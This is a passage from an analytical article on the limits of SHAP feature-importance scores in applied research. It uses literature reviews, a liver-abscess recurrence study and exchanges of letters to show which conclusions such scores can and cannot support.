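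The 42% figure also doesn't carry over to other fields. Business researchers often use regression to measure how variables are related, and someone trained to read coefficients may read SHAP scores the same way. A hospital team that wants an early warning system may care only about the predictions. But medical papers often call their top-ranked features "risk factors", as the hypertension study did. The share in medicine could therefore be lower or higher.

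### Unsupported conclusions and false ones

A conclusion can be true even if the scores don't support it. For example, a hotel study that inferred from a SHAP plot that guests prefer clean rooms would count towards the 42%, even though its conclusion is correct.

How researchers read the scores partly determines how many of these conclusions are false. The first version of Wang and colleagues' study compared the sign of each score with the sign of the true effect, and the two often disagreed, even when the true effects were linear and the features independent. SHAP did better in the later simulations, which compared changes in scores instead of signs. A researcher who infers a direction from the sign of a single score will therefore make many more mistakes than one who compares the red and blue dots in a beeswarm plot.

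The same feature ranking can lead to both true and false conclusions, as a study of liver abscesses shows. *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 829 patients with abscesses caused by the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Its XGBoost model predicts which patients will have another abscess after treatment. The three features with the highest SHAP scores were procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), a score for organ failure and type 2 diabetes.

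The researchers built the model with patients from two hospitals and then tested it at a third. They also published the features of patients with and without a recurrence, so readers can check the three features directly:

| | Training data, no recurrence | Training data, recurrence | Third hospital, no recurrence | Third hospital, recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median procalcitonin (ng/mL) | 2.55 | 22.3 | 4.3 | 18.8 |
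| Median organ-failure score | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Share with type 2 diabetes | 39% | 65% | 51% | 48% |

The patterns for procalcitonin and organ failure held at the third hospital, but the one for diabetes disappeared. Only 21 patients there had a recurrence, so chance may explain part of the difference. The data from the third hospital don't support the conclusion that diabetes makes recurrence more likely, though it may well do so, since diabetes weakens the immune system, as the researchers point out.

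This did not show in the model's accuracy, which was higher at the third hospital (AUC 0.904) than for test patients from the first two (0.868). A model can keep predicting well when one of its top features stops being informative, because the other features can be enough to predict the outcome.

### Whether authors test their explanations

Mainali and Weber asked whether researchers who call a model explainable check the explanation in any way. They examined 187 free-to-read applied papers from 2016 to 2022 that used SHAP, LIME or a similar method. Of these, 152 (81%) included no test of the explanations. Among the 102 papers that used the standard SHAP software, 92 included no test.

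The criterion was easy to meet, since any experiment on the quality of the explanations counted, even a case study. Of the 35 papers that met it, 16 introduced a new method, which the researchers had a special reason to test.

This doesn't mean that 90% of SHAP papers are wrong. A team that reports only how a model's predictions divide among its inputs may need little more than a clear description of its method. Another team could pass by showing that its explanations match the model and still have no support for a claim about patients. Only one person read the papers for the review, which covers no work since 2022.

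Hettikankanamage and colleagues found somewhat better evaluation practices. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed evaluated explanations by computation, perhaps because the studies come from more selective journals. But none included a structured test of whether people could use the explanations.

Weak reporting of the models adds to the problem. *Assessing supervised machine learning practice in urban water networks* examines more than 100 articles and finds that only about a third documented basic steps such as feature scaling or automatic tuning. The review doesn't assess SHAP, but readers can't judge what a ranking means without knowing how the researchers built the model.

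Review articles can also treat feature rankings as findings about health. Estrella and colleagues recorded which features stood out in each study's explanation plots, and concluded that lifestyle components "consistently ranked among the top features". But they had included only studies that analysed lifestyle data. If most of a model's inputs describe diet, sleep and exercise, some of these will rank near the top even if the model predicts badly. To support a conclusion about health, a tally of rankings would have to account for what other features each model had and how well the model predicted.

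### Disputes over particular papers

Some researchers have challenged SHAP rankings in letters to journals. The most persistent is Yoshiyasu Takefuji, whose letters span several fields. In *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning* (2025), he criticised a study by Maußner and colleagues in *Water Research*, arguing that SHAP scores inherit the model's biases and that no true importance values exist to check them against. In *Critical evaluation of feature importance assessment in FFNN-based models* (2025), he objected that a neural network's accuracy in predicting the properties of solvents doesn't show that its importance scores are accurate.

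That last objection is correct, as diabetes in the liver study illustrates. The lack of true values is a weaker objection, because it applies only to "importance" without a definition. A score has a correct value once the researcher has specified the model, the value function and the background data.

Takefuji proposes rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, as a remedy. These measure how consistently one variable rises with another. They test simple claims about the data well, but they don't solve the harder problems. In the invented cohort where copper has no effect on hypertension, the Spearman correlation between the two is about 0.21, which with 1,000 people would give a p-value below one in a billion. A rank correlation can also miss a strong relationship. If the outcome is x² and x is spread evenly around 0, Spearman's correlation is 0, although x completely determines the outcome.

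Authors have replied to several such letters. An early reply, *SHAP Model Explainability in ECMO* (Stephens, Šeman and Hodgson, 2023), defended a model that predicts deaths among patients on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. *Addressing bias in feature importances derived from XGBoost* (Atias and Obolski, 2025) responded to a letter about a study of opioid use, and *Response to the Letter* (Fu, Mei and colleagues) responded to one about a study of thyroid tumours.

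In materials science, Gu and Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Response to “Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design”* that they had only summarised the disputed analysis, which came from a fuel cell study by Ding and colleagues. That team had compared nine types of model, checked the SHAP ranking against several other methods, and run experiments. Gu and Zhang agreed that feature importance has no definitive ground truth, but doubted that the commenter's preferred methods would work on nonlinear or noisy data. Those methods are unsupervised. They look for patterns in the inputs without using the outcome, so by themselves they can't show which inputs matter for a fuel cell's performance. The experiments are the best part of the defence because their results don't depend on SHAP.

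In *Response to “Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution”*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) answered criticism by Souichi Oka and colleagues of their study of chemical changes to circular RNA. They described SHAP as an exploratory tool, not as definitive evidence of causal mechanisms. They also explained that they had used two XGBoost models, one that predicted the changes from the signals of a sequencing device and another that used features of the genetic sequence and supplied the SHAP scores. The scores therefore describe only the second model. The first model's accuracy can't support them, so readers need to know how well the second model predicts.

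The exchange with the most direct consequences for patients concerns falls in Parkinson's disease. Two letters had questioned the SHAP results for a reduced sense of smell and for a motor symptom score. Malaguti, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Comments on the Article “Machine Learning Predicts Risk of Falls”*, cautioned against reading too much into the effects of single features, especially when confounding is possible. They suggested that the pattern for motor symptoms may arise because patients with advanced disease receive closer care and therefore have a lower risk of falling. If so, the model's lower prediction for these patients is correct, but a clinic that relaxed their care because of it could cause falls.

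These letters show that the problems occur in real papers, but not how often. The writers choose which papers to criticise, and one person can send nearly the same objection to many journals.

### Caveats in recent papers

Many papers from 2026 warn readers not to interpret SHAP scores causally. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, is unusually clear that a high score for embryo quality or a woman's age is no evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. A review of liver surgery, *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, makes the same point about the risk of liver failure. In cancer genetics, Nativel and colleagues advise treating a high-scoring feature as a hypothesis to confirm in independent groups of patients or in laboratory experiments, because correlated genes can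 share or exchange importance arbitrarily.

But a caveat in one part of a paper doesn't always affect the rest. The liver abscess study states that it "strictly distinguished" associations from causal plausibility. Its abstract has no such warning and ends by recommending the tool for "personalized interventions". The discussion gives a biological mechanism for almost every feature in the model. The caption of one SHAP plot describes each dot as a child, although the study excluded everyone under 18. Some of the text about SHAP was evidently not written for this study, and caveats can become stock phrases in the same way.

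Titles and headings can also weaken a caveat. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* calls its rankings "hypothesis-generating and model-specific", but many readers will take "determinants" to mean causes. A study of brain haemorrhage, *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, has a section on "SHAP and causal inference analysis" that includes a diagram of hypothetical causal pathways and then states that SHAP doesn't infer causality.

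Some guidance still encourages the broader reading. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* suggests that interpretability "can transform statistical predictions into clinical insights". Its example is a study of 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which SHAP ranked sedative use among the most influential predictors. Doctors often sedate the sickest patients, just as they often give vasopressors to the sickest patients with sepsis, so the ranking is no reason to withhold sedatives.

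These examples don't establish that practice is improving. Showing that would require counting both the caveats and the claims they are supposed to limit in comparable papers from different years. Most of the caveats address only causal claims, so a paper that includes one can still present an unstable ranking, or an association that doesn't hold at another hospital.

Changes in method are a better sign than changes in wording. *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer’s disease classifiers*, from October 2026, computes scores only for people whose data the model hasn't seen. The researchers divide each group of participants into ten parts, train the model on nine, explain its predictions for the tenth, and repeat this for each part. For the linear model, they name the interventional rule and the background data. They also check whether the same bacteria rank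 highly in different groups of participants. Explaining predictions for new people doesn't by itself prevent noise from getting high scores. Comparing groups is a stronger test, since chance patterns rarely repeat.

### Which results survive

How much SHAP's limits weaken a paper depends on what the paper was meant to show. The table sorts common results by how much these limits affect them.

| Result | What the limits imply | Evidence on frequency |
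|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance | Nothing changes, because researchers compute SHAP scores after training. | The question doesn't arise, though other faults can inflate accuracy. |
| Description of a fitted model | It survives if the paper defines the score. | The reviews don't count how many papers name the value function and background data. |
| Ranking of groups of related features | It usually survives retraining. | The evidence comes from simulations, not from a survey of papers. |
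| Fine ranking among correlated features | Retraining may reverse it. | 52 of 77 public datasets had at least one unstable pair, but the share of published rankings is unknown. |
| Directional advice | It needs a direct test of the model, and advice about people also needs evidence from outside the model. | Direction is one of the three main types of conclusion in business papers, without a separate count. |
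| Causal conclusion | It needs a trial or another source of causal evidence. | The 42% of business papers includes some, without a separate count. |

Many medical papers mainly offer a prediction model and add a SHAP plot to make the model easier to accept. If the plot's interpretation fails, the model may still identify high-risk patients correctly. The liver abscess tool could be useful even if diabetes is irrelevant, as long as it keeps predicting well at new hospitals. In research on heavy metals, however, the purpose is often to find "risk drivers". If the ranking is unsupported, such a study may have little left to offer, because nobody intended to use its model for prediction.

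A description of a fitted model can also be useful without supporting any claim about the world. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes a team that built a model to predict who would return to hospital within 90 days after an admission for a respiratory illness. The SHAP plots linked longer hospital stays to a lower predicted risk of readmission, which surprised the clinicians. The data scientists checked how they had defined the outcome and found that they had started the 90-day period at admission instead of discharge. Patients who were still in hospital after 90 days couldn't be readmitted in that period, so the model had learned to rate them as low risk. The scores helped the team find and correct the error because they accurately described the faulty model.

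Two people could get a better estimate for a whole field by independently classifying the claims in 400 randomly chosen SHAP papers and recording whether each paper reports the checks its claims need. The sample would give the share of papers with unsupported claims to within about five percentage points, not counting mistakes in classification. To find out how many of those claims are false, researchers would also have to retrain the models where the data are available and test the associations on new patients, borrowers or rivers.
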